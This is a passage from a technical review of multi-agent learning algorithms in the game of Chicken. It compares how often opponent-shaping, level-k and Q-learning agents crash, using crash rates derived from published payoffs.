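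Some starting policies avoid this. Suppose one LOLA agent starts with a 50% chance of going straight and the other with 90%. For the first agent, the naive part is −89 and the shaping term only +41, because an opponent at 90% responds less to shaping. Its log-odds fall by 12 and it swerves. The second agent's log-odds rise by 47, so the pair settles on one of the pure equilibria. The 86% therefore probably combines many starting pairs that crash permanently with a minority that never crash after the first update.

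An opponent can beat LOLA by committing to go straight first. The shaping term contains the factor (q(1 − q))², which is zero against a player certain to go straight, so LOLA learns like a naive learner and swerves. But in the main experiment M-FOS starts from a random policy, and by the time it can choose its own, LOLA has usually made its first update and is going straight. M-FOS then does best by swerving, which gives it a payoff of −0.94. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its starting policy as well, its payoff rose to 0.5.

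### Which rounds the averages include

That improvement came with a crash rate about fourteen times as high, 0.5% compared with 0.035%. One possible explanation is that M-FOS goes straight from the start and LOLA's random opening policy leads to a crash half of the time. If LOLA then yields for the other 99 of 100 steps, the overall crash rate is 0.5%, and the average payoffs are 0.495 for M-FOS and −1.495 for LOLA, which round to the published 0.5 and −1.5. M-FOS's higher average would then include a 50% chance of losing 100 on the first step.

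This reconstruction includes the opening policies, but the naive pair's average of 0.0 can't include them. Two random policies crash a quarter of the time, which lowers each player's expected payoff by 25 in the opening round, or by 0.25 per round when averaged over 100 steps. With the opening round included, the naive pair would have averaged about −0.25. After the first update, the large gradient has made most naive pairs almost certain to swerve, so an average that starts there would be very close to zero.

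The paper doesn't state which updates its averages cover. They most likely exclude the random opening round, except where the algorithm itself chose the opening policy. Whether they do matters for measuring how often agents crash while learning. Counting the opening round would raise the naive pair's crash rate over 100 steps from 0% to about 0.25%, and the rate for LOLA with a naive learner from 0.015% to about 0.26%, but it would barely change the LOLA pair's rate.

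### The tandem game and the charge of arrogance

Four years before these results, Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) showed in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* that two LOLA agents can harm each other, and called the behaviour arrogant. "Arrogant" refers to the learning rule, which accounts for how the other player will adapt but not for how that player may shape the agent in return.

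Their example is a tandem bicycle whose riders face in opposite directions. One pedals with force x and the other with force y, where negative numbers mean pedalling backwards. To move together they need x and y to cancel out, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses, which they want to make small, are

(x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y.

Naive learners settle where x + y = 1, and their losses then add up to zero. LOLA agents can't stay there. Each one's formula predicts that pedalling harder will make the other ease off, so both pedal harder. They come to rest where

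x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α),

with α the learning rate. At α = 0.1 that is 4/3, and the average loss is 4/9 per rider. Letcher and colleagues ran the game 300 times and found these losses. Both riders are worse off than if neither had tried to shape the other, although the damage is mild because the cost of disagreement grows smoothly. In Chicken, the same mistake costs each player 100.

Their remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), builds on an older rule called LookAhead. A LookAhead learner predicts the other player's next step and responds to it, but doesn't try to influence it. SOS adds as much of LOLA's shaping term as it can without reversing LookAhead's direction, and adds less near a resting point of the game. SOS provably converges to stable resting points when it starts near them and its learning rate is small enough. In the tandem game, it always reached the better outcome.

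There is still a reason to use LOLA. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, paired LOLA with SOS in the tandem game and found that LOLA exploits SOS. He proposed treating the choice of algorithm as a game between the people who deploy the agents. In the tandem game, this choice is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because two SOS agents do better than two LOLA agents, but LOLA is the better choice against either.

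Applying Hutter's idea to Lu and colleagues' table gives another game of Chicken. If both deployers choose naive learners, each earns 0. If only one switches to LOLA, that deployer earns 0.94 and the other earns −0.97. If both switch, each earns −85.96. The straight threshold of this larger game is 0.94/(0.94 + 84.99), or 1.1%, so LOLA is the better choice only for a deployer who thinks the chance of meeting another LOLA agent is below that. Testing LOLA only against naive learners would make it look like the better choice for every deployer.

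### The same payoffs in COLA

*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the arrogance comes from a false assumption. Each LOLA agent assumes that the other is a naive learner, even when both use LOLA. If this causes the arrogance, correcting the assumption should make the agents less arrogant.

One correction is to use higher-order LOLA. Second-order LOLA assumes that the other player uses ordinary LOLA, third-order LOLA assumes second-order LOLA, and so on, but these predictions may never converge. Consistent LOLA (COLA) instead searches directly for a pair of update rules in which each is the right response to the other. It represents both rules as neural networks and trains them to reduce a consistency loss, the gap between the update a rule makes and the one it should make given the other's rule. A loss of zero means that both agents predict each other correctly.

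Willi and colleagues measured this loss in Chicken using the same payoffs as Lu and colleagues. The look-ahead rate is the size of the learning step each agent assumes the other will take.

| Look-ahead rate | LOLA | Fourth-order LOLA | SOS | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0.000000006 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 12.0 | 73.3 | 2.7 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 643 | 4,320 | 475 | 0.03 |
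| 1.0 | 2,429 | 46,637 | 1,494 | 0.01 |

Going up to fourth order makes the predictions almost perfect at the lowest rate, but worse at rates of 0.1 and above. COLA stays close to consistent at every rate.

At high look-ahead rates, ordinary LOLA and SOS crashed, while fourth-order LOLA and COLA swerved. Inconsistency doesn't explain the crashes, because fourth-order LOLA's consistency loss is nearly seven times LOLA's at a rate of 0.5. The COLA paper also proves that, in the tandem game, even a pair of perfectly consistent rules can push both players away from every good resting point. It concludes that opponent shaping can be arrogant even when each player models the other correctly.

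How LOLA calculates the payoff after the other player's predicted step mattered more. Foerster and colleagues approximated this payoff with a first-order Taylor expansion, which extends it in a straight line from its current slope. Willi and colleagues tested both this approximation and the exact calculation, and found a difference only in Chicken, where the approximate version crashed and the exact one swerved.

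The approximation can fail badly with these numbers. If the naive opponent starts with a 50% probability of going straight, its log-odds fall by 12.25 and its true probability drops to almost zero. A straight line with the initial slope of 0.25 lowers the probability by 306 percentage points, to −256%. The approximation then predicts a payoff of about 131 for the LOLA agent, although the highest payoff in the game is 1. The severe crash payoff makes the predicted step so long and the error so large.

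SOS fails for a related reason, which Hutter identified. Its safeguard keeps its update pointed in the same direction as LookAhead's, which can be the wrong direction in Chicken. When both players start at 50%, the naive push toward going straight is −12.25, but LookAhead adds 77 because it calculates its update as if the other player had already swerved. Foerster and colleagues left this term out of LOLA. The result is +64, so LookAhead goes straight, and SOS does too because it must agree with LookAhead.

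Hutter found the same difference between exact and approximate versions with milder payoffs of 30, 0, 40 and −30. His agents could also predict each other's choices before moving. He ran each setting 100 times for 1,000 updates and varied the look-ahead rate from well below the actual learning rate to far above it. With the approximation and a high look-ahead rate, both LOLA and SOS pairs ended up crashing. With exact calculation, LOLA pairs most often swerved together at intermediate rates, and in SOS pairs one agent yielded to the other, as in naive pairs.

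The two 2022 papers agree that the approximate version of LOLA crashes, if that is the version Lu and colleagues ran. The formula they print is for the exact version, which swerved in Willi and colleagues' tests but crashes in 86% of rounds here. However, their description of LOLA's behavior fits the approximate version better. From a start of 50% each, the approximate rule makes the agent virtually certain to go straight after one update, as they report. The exact rule would raise the log-odds of going straight by only 0.25, to a probability of 56%.

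The step sizes also differ, with Lu and colleagues using a learning rate of 1 and Willi and colleagues plotting outcomes at rates of 0.04 and 0.5. It is unclear why exact LOLA ended up swerving, since its first small step from 50% is still towards going straight. The safest conclusion is that the 86% crash rate applies to one version of LOLA at one step size, and that other methods with the same aim avoided crashing on the same payoffs.

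### Opponent shapers in a 2026 tournament

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament that tests whether shapers still crash when the crash payoff is mild and the agents learn from sampled play. The payoffs were 3, 1, 4 and 0. With these payoffs, the straight threshold is one half and players at the mixed equilibrium crash in 25% of rounds. Each pair played 128 series of 50 matches, with 20 rounds in a match, and most agents updated their policies between matches. Policies could depend on the previous round.

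The entrants included M-FOS, SHAPER and a version of LOLA that estimates the other player's policy from its actions. As Garcia Segura and colleagues explain, SHAPER simplifies M-FOS by combining its two levels into one recurrent network (a network with memory). The organisers also entered their own method, DUOS, which learns an update rule that uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs. In Chicken, they entered a rule they had trained on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

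With these payoffs T + S is less than 2R, so average returns give only a range for the crash rate. For the pairs that crash most, the gap between the two returns narrows the range to a fraction of a percentage point. These rates are also derived, and they cover the whole learning period:

| Pairing | Average payoffs | Derived crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER and LOLA | 0.23 and 0.06 | 94% |
| M-FOS and SHAPER | 0.06 and 0.26 | 94% |
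| SHAPER and DUOS | 0.27 and 0.07 | 93% |
| M-FOS and DUOS | 0.30 and 0.11 | 92% |
| M-FOS and LOLA | 0.38 and 0.11 | 90% |
| M-FOS and naive learner | 3.91 and 0.98 | 2% |
| LOLA and naive learner | 3.18 and 2.34 | 0% to 3% |
| DUOS and DUOS | 2.92 each | 0% to 3% |

M-FOS and SHAPER now behave as LOLA did with a crash payoff of −100. Both earn close to the maximum of 4 against a naive learner, and they crash in at least nine rounds out of ten with each other, with LOLA and with DUOS. Any agent in those pairings could have earned 1 per round by swerving against an opponent that kept going straight, but most earned less than 0.3. Some shapers crash less often: LOLA and DUOS average 2.54 and 2.44 against each other, so they crash in at most about 17% of rounds. Lee and colleagues suggest that M-FOS and SHAPER behave this way because they trained only against naive learners, which reward going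 straight.

The training partners also explain why the tournament result for M-FOS seems to contradict the earlier one. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, two M-FOS agents crashed in only about 0.01% of rounds, but they had gradually switched from naive partners to each other during training. The tournament version had not made this switch, and its score against a copy of itself was among the lowest. DUOS had spent 40% of its initial training in self-play and hardly ever crashes with itself, although the self-play didn't help it against M-FOS or SHAPER.

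LOLA's self-play result is less extreme here. Lee and colleagues report it only as a score of 0.516, on a scale from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best. No agent can average less than 0 in this game, and the best pair averages about 2.9, so two LOLA agents must average roughly 1.5 or more, which means they crash at most about 50% of the time.

The tournament shows that sampled play doesn't prevent these crashes, but it isn't a larger-scale repeat of the experiment with a crash payoff of −100. The 86% comes from agents with single-number policies, exact gradients and full knowledge of the other player's policy. Foerster and colleagues trained LOLA agents with deep recurrent networks on sampled play in a grid game about collecting coins, and the agents learned to cooperate. Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that LOLA's second derivatives are very noisy when an agent estimates them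 from samples. In Chicken, that noise might steer some pairs away from crashing before both players become certain of going straight, or it might push others into it.

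## Agents that expect the other player to give way

Two LOLA agents crash because each calculates its step as if the other were about to yield. An agent can make the same mistake without learning anything. Waldner and colleagues included such an agent when they compared ordinary learners with simulated humans, and two copies of it crashed in every round.

### The aware agent's calculation

The experiment has three kinds of agent. The first, labelled the "AI", is an ordinary Q-learner. The second, the "learning human", also learns Q-values but chooses actions using prospect theory, a model of human choice in which losses weigh more than equal gains and people overestimate small probabilities. The third, the "aware human", knows the payoffs from the start and never learns. Both learners store their Q-values in tables, so the experiment involves no deep learning. Each run lasted 50,000 rounds,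 with payoffs of 0, −1, 1 and −10.

In every round, the aware agent considers each of its two actions and works out the other player's best reply:

1. If it swerves, the other player gets 0 for swerving and 1 for going straight. The best reply is to go straight, which leaves the aware agent with −1.
2. If it goes straight, the other player gets −1 for swerving and −10 for going straight. The best reply is to swerve, which gives the aware agent 1.

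An agent that expects the other player to give way goes straight. It assumes the other player will respond sensibly by swerving, so changing its own crash payoff from −10 to −100 would not change its choice. Loss aversion doesn't make the agent swerve either, since it only makes the −1 from swerving look worse.

The calculation would be correct if the other player saw the move before replying. In Chicken both players move at once, so two aware agents crash because each expects the other to give way. Each loses 10 per round, and neither ever adjusts.

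The same agent does well against learners. A learner facing an opponent that always goes straight gets −10 for going straight and −1 for swerving, so it soon assigns swerving the higher Q-value. It then swerves in every round, apart from occasional exploratory moves. Waldner and colleagues found this for learners without memory and for learners that remember the last two rounds.

They also looked for signs that loss aversion would put the learning human at a disadvantage. This is reasonable to expect, because the learning human should yield much more readily than an ordinary Q-learner. An ordinary Q-learner should swerve once the chance of the other player going straight exceeds 10%. With the paper's parameters, the learning human should swerve once that chance exceeds only about 2%, because it treats a loss of 10 as about 17 and a 2% chance as about 6%.

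However, the Q-learner had no clear advantage, and in the version without memory the learning human did better under two of the three rules for setting its reference point, the payoff from which it measures gains and losses. The 2% threshold assumes a reference point of 0. One of those two rules sets the reference point to the opponent's recent average payoff. If the opponent has been winning and the reference point has risen to 1, swerving counts as a loss even when both players swerve. The threshold then rises to about 7%, which makes the learning human less likely to give way.

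### Why action frequencies don't give the crash rate

Without memory, most pairs reached a pure equilibrium. In a few unstable pairs, one player swerved about 95% of the time and the other about 50%. This is not an equilibrium for ordinary Q-learners, because the second player would earn more by never swerving. Against a player that goes straight 5% of the time, going straight earns 0.45 on average and swerving earns −0.05.

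Memory changed the results considerably. A Q-learner that observes the last two rounds keeps separate values for each of the 16 possible histories. Some pairs of these learners still settled on pure strategies, but in other pairs both players swerved about 80% of the time, and in still others both swerved about 60% of the time.

Multiplying these frequencies gives the crash rate only if the players choose independently. Without that assumption, if one player goes straight in a share u of the rounds and the other in a share v, the crash rate can be anything from u + v − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) up to the smaller of u and v.

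| How often the players swerve | Crash rate if independent | Possible crash rates | Average payoffs if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 50% | 2.5% | 0% to 5% | −0.70 and 0.20 |
| 80% each | 4% | 0% to 20% | −0.4 each |
| 60% each | 16% | 0% to 40% | −1.6 each |

The rewards suggest that the players with memory did not choose independently. Waldner and colleagues report that, under two of the three reference-point rules, both players' rewards went to 0 when two learners played each other. Since T + S = 2R in this game, the recovery formula applies, and it gives a crash rate of at most 1% if both players averaged within 0.1 of 0. Independent players who swerve 60% of the time would each lose 1.6 per round on average. The charts of action frequencies and rewards both cover the last 5,000 rounds, so a difference in timing can't explain the gap.

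The players most likely coordinated through their shared history. If each player swerves in 60% of rounds and they never crash, then exactly one swerves in 80% of rounds and both swerve in the other 20%. This would happen if they repeated a five-round cycle in which the first player goes straight twice, the second goes straight twice, and then both swerve once. Remembering the last two rounds is enough for each player to know where it is in the cycle. The paper doesn't report the sequences of moves, so the actual pattern may have been less regular.

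Averaging across runs could also give frequencies of 60% and rewards of 0 if individual runs had settled on different pure equilibria, with some runs of mutual swerving. This explanation is less likely because Waldner and colleagues say that runs varied, but not enough to put the groups of policies in doubt. They don't say under which reference-point rule the 60% pairs appeared. If those pairs appeared only under the third rule, the rewards near 0 would not apply to them. A count of the four joint outcomes would settle both questions.

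### Levels of reasoning

The aware agent assumes that the other player replies to its actual move. Level-k models assume only that the other player reasons one step less than the agent does. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) explains that a level-0 player follows a simple rule, and a player at each higher level chooses the best response to a player one level below.

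Suppose the level-0 player in Chicken tosses a coin. If the straight threshold is below one half, as it is for most of the payoffs discussed so far, the level-1 player swerves. The level-2 player expects this and goes straight, the level-3 player swerves, and so on. A level-1 and a level-2 player never crash with each other, but two level-2 players crash in every round because each wrongly assumes that the other is a level-1 player and will swerve.

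Models of road traffic often start from an aggressive level-0 driver who assumes that others will yield, so the levels above it alternate between cautious and aggressive. In the simulations in *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019), cautious level-1 cars and aggressive level-2 cars generally resolved who went first. Two level-1 cars sometimes got stuck, each waiting for the other.

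Caution does not always prevent collisions. *Act to Reason* (2021) placed simulated drivers in traffic where all the other drivers had the same level. Level-1 drivers had a collision rate of 1.5% among level-0 drivers but 20.7% among other level-1 drivers. Drivers at every fixed level did worse among drivers of their own level than among those one level below. In mixed traffic, a driver that could change its level while driving had fewer collisions than any fixed-level driver.

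### A level-2 learner against WoLF-PHC and LOQA

Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues combined level-k reasoning with Q-learning in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They tested their learners in repeated Chicken, where a player got 0 if both swerved, −2 for swerving alone, 1 for going straight alone and −4 for a crash. With these payoffs, going straight has the higher expected payoff when the other player's chance of going straight is below one third.

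The level-1 learner records how often the opponent has chosen each action and picks the best response to that record. The level-2 learner treats the opponent as a level-1 learner. It estimates the opponent's Q-values from the payoffs it sees the opponent receive, predicts the opponent's move from those values, and responds to the prediction.

One opponent was WoLF-PHC, a standard algorithm for games with several learners. It changes its policy in small steps when it is doing well and in larger steps when it is doing badly. The other was LOQA, an opponent-shaping method that Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) designed to produce cooperation. They tested it on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where it learned a policy close to tit-for-tat, and on a grid game about collecting coins, but not on Chicken.

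The payoffs below follow from the outcomes that Gallego and colleagues describe:

| Learner | Opponent | Who yields | Payoffs per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | WoLF-PHC | Learner | −2 and 1 |
| Level-2 | WoLF-PHC | Opponent | 1 and −2 |
| Level-1 | LOQA | Learner | −2 and 1 |
| Level-2 | LOQA | Neither | −4 each |
| Learner with several opponent models | LOQA | Learner | −2 and 1 |

The level-2 learner beats WoLF-PHC because WoLF-PHC adapts. Once the learner keeps going straight, swerving becomes WoLF-PHC's better choice, as the learner predicted.

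LOQA assumes that the other player is more likely to pick actions with higher Q-values, and that LOQA's own behaviour can change those values. This gives it a reason to punish defection and reward cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and to go straight in Chicken.

The size of this incentive is easy to work out. If LOQA goes straight with probability q, the other player's Q-values are 1 − 5q for going straight and −2q for swerving. LOQA models the chance of the other player going straight as

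1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − 3q))).

If LOQA always swerves, this chance is 73% and LOQA expects to earn −1.46 per round. If it always goes straight, the chance falls to 12% and its expected payoff rises to 0.40. So LOQA commits to going straight. (This calculation uses the simplest setting of the formula, but Gallego and colleagues found that their results did not depend on how sharply the probabilities respond to the Q-values.)

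When LOQA meets the level-2 learner, each wrongly predicts that the other will swerve. The level-2 learner predicts its opponent's move from estimated Q-values, not from the opponent's past moves, so crashes don't correct it. Each crash lowers its estimate of what the opponent gains by going straight, so it predicts a swerve with even higher probability next time. It accounts for the loss of 4 in a crash but continues to treat a crash as unlikely.

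Gallego and colleagues describe the two agents as locked into mutual defection and report no round at which either yields. POLA, a later refinement of LOLA, produced the same pattern. Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that LOQA can't shape opponents that don't act on Q-values as it assumes. The level-2 learner has Q-values, but it averages them over its prediction of what LOQA will do, so LOQA's actual behaviour has little influence on the learner's choice.

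The lock-in occurred in a simplified version of LOQA. Gallego and colleagues replaced LOQA's neural networks with tables and its sampled games with exact averages. This made the comparison cleaner, but it leaves open whether noisy training would sometimes break the lock-in.

### Choosing among models of the opponent

The last learner in the table uses several models of its opponent at once. It keeps a count for each model, adds one whenever that model predicts the opponent's move correctly, and weights the models by their counts. Against LOQA, it soon identifies its opponent as committed to going straight, and it yields.

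How many crashes this takes depends on the starting counts. Suppose the learner starts with a count of 9 for the opponent swerving and 1 for the opponent going straight. After n rounds in which the opponent goes straight, the predicted chance that it will do so again is (1 + n)/(10 + n). This exceeds the threshold of one third after four rounds, so four crashes are enough. With the same starting counts and a crash payoff of −100, as in the LOLA experiments, the threshold would be about 1% and the learner would swerve from the first round.

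Yielding cuts the learner's loss from 4 to 2 per round, the best it can do against an opponent that never swerves. Yielding also gives LOQA the outcome it was trying to force. The experiment shows how one flexible player can prevent a lock-in, but not what happens when two such players meet, because Gallego and colleagues tested theirs in Chicken only against other algorithms.

They also suggest a simpler rule for choosing a level, in which the learner starts low, moves up one level for a while, and stays there only if rewards improve. In this game, a level-1 learner that tried level 2 against WoLF-PHC would see its payoff rise from −2 to 1 and would stay. Against LOQA, its payoff would fall from −2 to −4 and it would return to level 1. That trial would consist of crashes, so the learner would lose a lot of reward if the crash payoff were severe.

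### Players that can predict each other

Better information about the other player might seem to solve the problem. Hutter tested this with agents that can simulate each other before moving, in Chicken with payoffs 30, 0, 40 and −30. Each agent's policy consists of four probabilities:

- the probability that it bases its move on a prediction of the other agent
- the probability that it swerves if it makes no prediction
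- the probability that it swerves after predicting that the other will swerve
- the probability that it swerves after predicting that the other will go straight.

If two agents each predict the other, the chain of predictions could go on forever, so each must act without a prediction at least 0.1% of the time.

Each agent simulates the other separately, with its own random draws, so this kind of prediction does not coordinate their actual moves. Hutter notes that the final choices are uncorrelated. A pair's crash rate is therefore the product of the two agents' frequencies of going straight, which is not true in the game with memory.

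Suppose two identical agents almost always predict each other's move, and each does the opposite of what it predicts, which is the best reply in Chicken. By symmetry, each goes straight about half the time, so they crash in about 25% of rounds, compared with 6.25% at this game's mixed equilibrium. Two agents that copy the predicted move, and swerve when they make no prediction, would always swerve. But a copying agent would crash in about 99.9% of rounds against an opponent that always goes straight.

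Hutter let the agents learn all four probabilities. Pairs of naive learners settled on one agent yielding, as they do without prediction. When agents anticipated each other's learning, one could gain at the other's expense. An SOS agent that looked further ahead than its opponent learned to stop predicting and always go straight, and its opponent yielded. Hutter compares this to a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, leaving only the other driver able to swerve.

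Looking further ahead did not always raise an agent's payoff. The table shows the average payoff of an exact LOLA agent in the final game after 1,000 updates, for different look-ahead rates of the agent and its opponent. The agents' actual learning rate was 1.

| Agent's look-ahead rate | Against 1 | Against 3 | Against 10 | Against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
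| 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

A rate of 3 is the best choice against every opponent, within the margin of error. Agents with rates of 10 or 30 nearly always yield to those with rates of 1 or 3. Hutter's explanation is that an agent looking too far ahead relies on its opponent continuing in its current direction for longer than the opponent does.

Someone choosing an agent to deploy would therefore pick a rate of 3. If both sides do this, each averages about 21, close to the 20 they would average if exactly one swerved, with either equally likely to do so. If both swerved, each would get 30. The same kind of agent cooperated almost fully in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken, predicting each other helped the agents little.

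Committing to going straight helps an agent only while the other player is still willing to yield. The approximate LOLA and SOS pairs that crashed at high look-ahead rates could also simulate each other, but seeing that the other agent is going straight doesn't help if the learning rule is still based on the assumption that it is about to give way.

Hutter also ran the game without prediction but with unlimited repetition and a memory of the previous round. Over a wide range of look-ahead rates, pairs swerved together more often than they did with mutual prediction. He points out that players in a repeated game respond to the same history, while players that predict each other each run a separate simulation.

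## Deep Q-networks and exploration noise

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates Q-values. Agents that use one usually explore by choosing a random move with probability ε, so they can crash even after settling on who yields. These random moves also affect what the agents learn, because each agent's partner sometimes goes straight at random.

### A signal that recommends moves

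Beliaev, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Correlated Equilibrium through Synchronized Exploration*, trained agents on repeated Chicken with payoffs 6, 2, 7, 0. Before each round, a program privately sends each agent a 0 or a 1. Half the time both get 0. Otherwise one agent, equally likely to be either, gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both learn to swerve on 0 and go straight on 1, they reach this game's best correlated equilibrium, in which they never crash and average 5.25 each.

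The agents have to learn what the numbers mean, and they gain little by obeying them. When an agent gets 0, the signal to swerve, its partner also got 0 with probability 2/3. If the partner obeys, the expected payoff is (2/3) × 6 + (1/3) × 2 = 4.67 for swerving and (2/3) × 7 = 4.67 for going straight. A signal that recommended mutual swerving more often would raise the pair's payoff if both obeyed, but an agent told to swerve would then do better by going straight.

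Three methods settled on one player always yielding, for an average payoff of 4.5: DQNs that explored independently, the policy gradient method REINFORCE, and MADDPG, a multi-agent method in which each agent's training takes the other agents' policies into account. Beliaev and colleagues then synchronized the DQNs' exploration, so that with probability ε both agents chose at random in the same round, and otherwise both followed their policies. These agents reached the correlated equilibrium.

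LOLA had the highest average return but did not settle on any equilibrium, so Beliaev and colleagues left it out of their comparison. They argued that its behaviour violates self-interest. That is true of a single round, but in a repeated game mutual swerving can be in each player's interest if going straight brings retaliation later.

The paper gives no crash counts. An average of 5.25 is by itself consistent with any crash rate from 0% to 12.5%. LOLA's average was higher, so its agents must have swerved together in at least half of the rounds and crashed in less than 12.5%, far below the 86% for two LOLA agents with a crash payoff of −100.

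### How synchronizing changes the Q-values

When agents explore independently, each usually tries its less-used action while its partner is following a learned policy. When their exploration is synchronized, each tries that action only while its partner is also choosing at random. Whatever the partner's policy, a synchronized agent's Q-value for its less-used action is therefore the average payoff against a partner that picks both actions with equal probability, which is 3.5 for going straight and 4 for swerving.

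This breaks up a pair in which one player always yields. With ε at 0.1, the yielding agent's Q-value for swerving settles near 2.1, below the 3.5 for going straight, so it stops yielding. If the agents explored independently, the two values would be 2.2 and 0.35, and it would carry on. The same calculation shows which other patterns can last:

| Behaviour apart from exploration | Average payoff | Lasts with independent exploration | Lasts with synchronized exploration |
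|---|---|---|---|
| One always yields | 4.5 | Yes | No |
| Both obey the signal | 5.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Both always swerve | 6 | No | Yes |

Synchronized agents could therefore also have ignored the signal and always swerved, scoring 6 each. Neither would discover that going straight against a swerving partner scores 7, because whenever one agent tries it, the other is choosing its move by coin toss. The calculation doesn't explain why the DQNs learned to use the signal instead. It treats Q-values as simple averages, while a network's estimates are noisier and shift as it trains.

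Synchronized exploration breaks up the yielding arrangement only because the crash payoff is mild. If a crash gave −10 and the other payoffs were 0, −1 and 1, going straight against a partner that picks each action half the time would average −4.5, while yielding to a partner that always goes straight would give −1. The yielding agent would then keep yielding whether or not exploration was synchronized.

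### The grid game

The method failed in Grandmas' Cookies, a larger game that Beliaev and colleagues designed. Two children are on a 3 × 3 grid that contains their grandmother's house. Each can move in four directions, eat cookies or do nothing. When both are at the house and only one eats, that child gets 1 and the other gets −4. If neither eats, both get 0. If both eat, each gets 1, but the house moves to another square and they have to walk to it, losing reward at every step.

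The first three payoffs equal those of the matrix game minus 6, so eating together corresponds to a crash and should be worth −6 in total. Each child gets 1 immediately, so the walk has to carry a penalty of about 7. An agent has no reason to avoid a crash until it learns to connect that later penalty to the cookies.

The children received the same signal as in the matrix game, but it did not affect their Q-values. Beliaev and colleagues note that nothing directly rewards an agent for linking its actions to the signal. They suggest making exploration depend on the signal, so that agents try the recommended combinations more often.

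### Crashes caused by exploration alone

Since an exploring agent picks either action with equal probability, it departs from its preferred action in ε/2 of the rounds. If one player yields and both explore independently, they crash when the yielding player goes straight by accident and the other does not swerve by accident. The probability of this is

(1 − ε/2)(ε/2).

If both players prefer to swerve, they crash only when both go straight by accident in the same round, which has probability (ε/2)². With synchronized exploration, both choose at random in a fraction ε of rounds and crash in a quarter of those, so the crash rate is ε/4 for any pair that doesn't otherwise crash.

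| Behaviour apart from exploration | Independent, ε = 0.1 | Independent, ε = 0.01 | Synchronized, ε = 0.1 | Synchronized, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One always yields | 4.75% | 0.50% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Both always swerve | 0.25% | 0.0025% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Both obey the signal | 2.5% | 0.25% | 2.5% | 0.25% |

Synchronizing the players' exploration nearly halves the crash rate when only one player yields, but at ε = 0.1 it multiplies the rate by ten when both swerve. It doesn't change the overall crash rate of a pair that obeys the signal, because one player yields in half of that pair's rounds and both swerve in the other half.

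Even a little exploration can lower payoffs noticeably when crashes are severe. With a crash payoff of −100, players at the mixed equilibrium crash in 0.01% of rounds. A pair in which one player has learned to always yield crashes about 50 times as often when both players explore at ε = 0.01, and each player loses about 0.5 per round to those crashes. If the experimenter switches exploration off during evaluation, the same pair never crashes.

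### Noise that teaches both players to swerve

Exploration also changes which action pays better. A partner that prefers to swerve still goes straight in ε/2 of the rounds when it explores independently. Going straight against it pays only while ε/2 is below the straight threshold, so the highest workable exploration rate is twice the threshold:

| R, S, T, P | Straight threshold | Going straight pays if ε is below |
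|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 7, 0 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 2, 1, 3, −5 | 1/7 | 0.29 |
| 0, −1, 1, −10 | 1/10 | 0.20 |
| 0, −1, 1, −100 | 1/100 | 0.02 |

Above this limit, swerving is the better choice for both players, whichever action the partner prefers. Two independent explorers therefore both learn to swerve, and this takes less noise in a more dangerous game. At ε = 0.1, both players learn to swerve if the crash payoff is −100, but with payoffs 6, 2, 7, 0, one player still has a reason to go straight.

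Most training schedules lower ε over time, which can bring that reason back. With a crash payoff of −10, Waldner and colleagues lowered ε from 0.3 to 0.01, crossing the limit of 0.20.

Lowering ε can increase the number of crashes. Suppose a pair has learned to swerve together with a crash payoff of −100 and ε at 0.1, so that it crashes in 0.25% of rounds. Lowering ε to 0.01 reduces the crash rate to 0.0025% if both players keep swerving. But if one of them learns to go straight, which now has a higher expected payoff, the crash rate rises to 0.50%, twice the original rate.

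That discovery takes time, because an agent updates its estimate for an action only when it takes that action. *Dynamic Analysis of Multiagent Q-learning with ǫ-greedy Exploration* (Gomes and Kowalczyk, 2009) models this for two Q-learners, with each estimate changing at a speed proportional to how often the agent chooses that action. Gomes and Kowalczyk tested the model on games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the same reasoning gives a rough figure for Chicken.

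Against a partner that prefers to swerve, going straight earns an average of 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 at ε = 0.1 and 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495 at ε = 0.01. Swerving earns about zero at ε = 0.01. If ε drops from 0.1 to 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.01, the agent has to go straight about 220 times before its estimate of that action's value rises from −4.05 to above the value of swerving. It goes straight in only 0.5% of rounds, so this takes about 44,000 rounds. Even without a crash, it takes about 32,000 rounds.

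An agent whose exploration rate ε drops quickly to zero may never learn that going straight has become profitable, and the pair will keep swerving. A DQN can be even slower to learn this, because it usually trains on a stored sample of past rounds, many from when ε was higher. Two experiments that end at the same ε could therefore produce different conventions because one trained for longer.

### Experiments with different kinds of noise

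Several studies examine exploration in Chicken or equivalent games, but they report policies, average rewards or the share of agents that swerve, rather than crash rates. The rates below are derived from those results or from the studies' equations.

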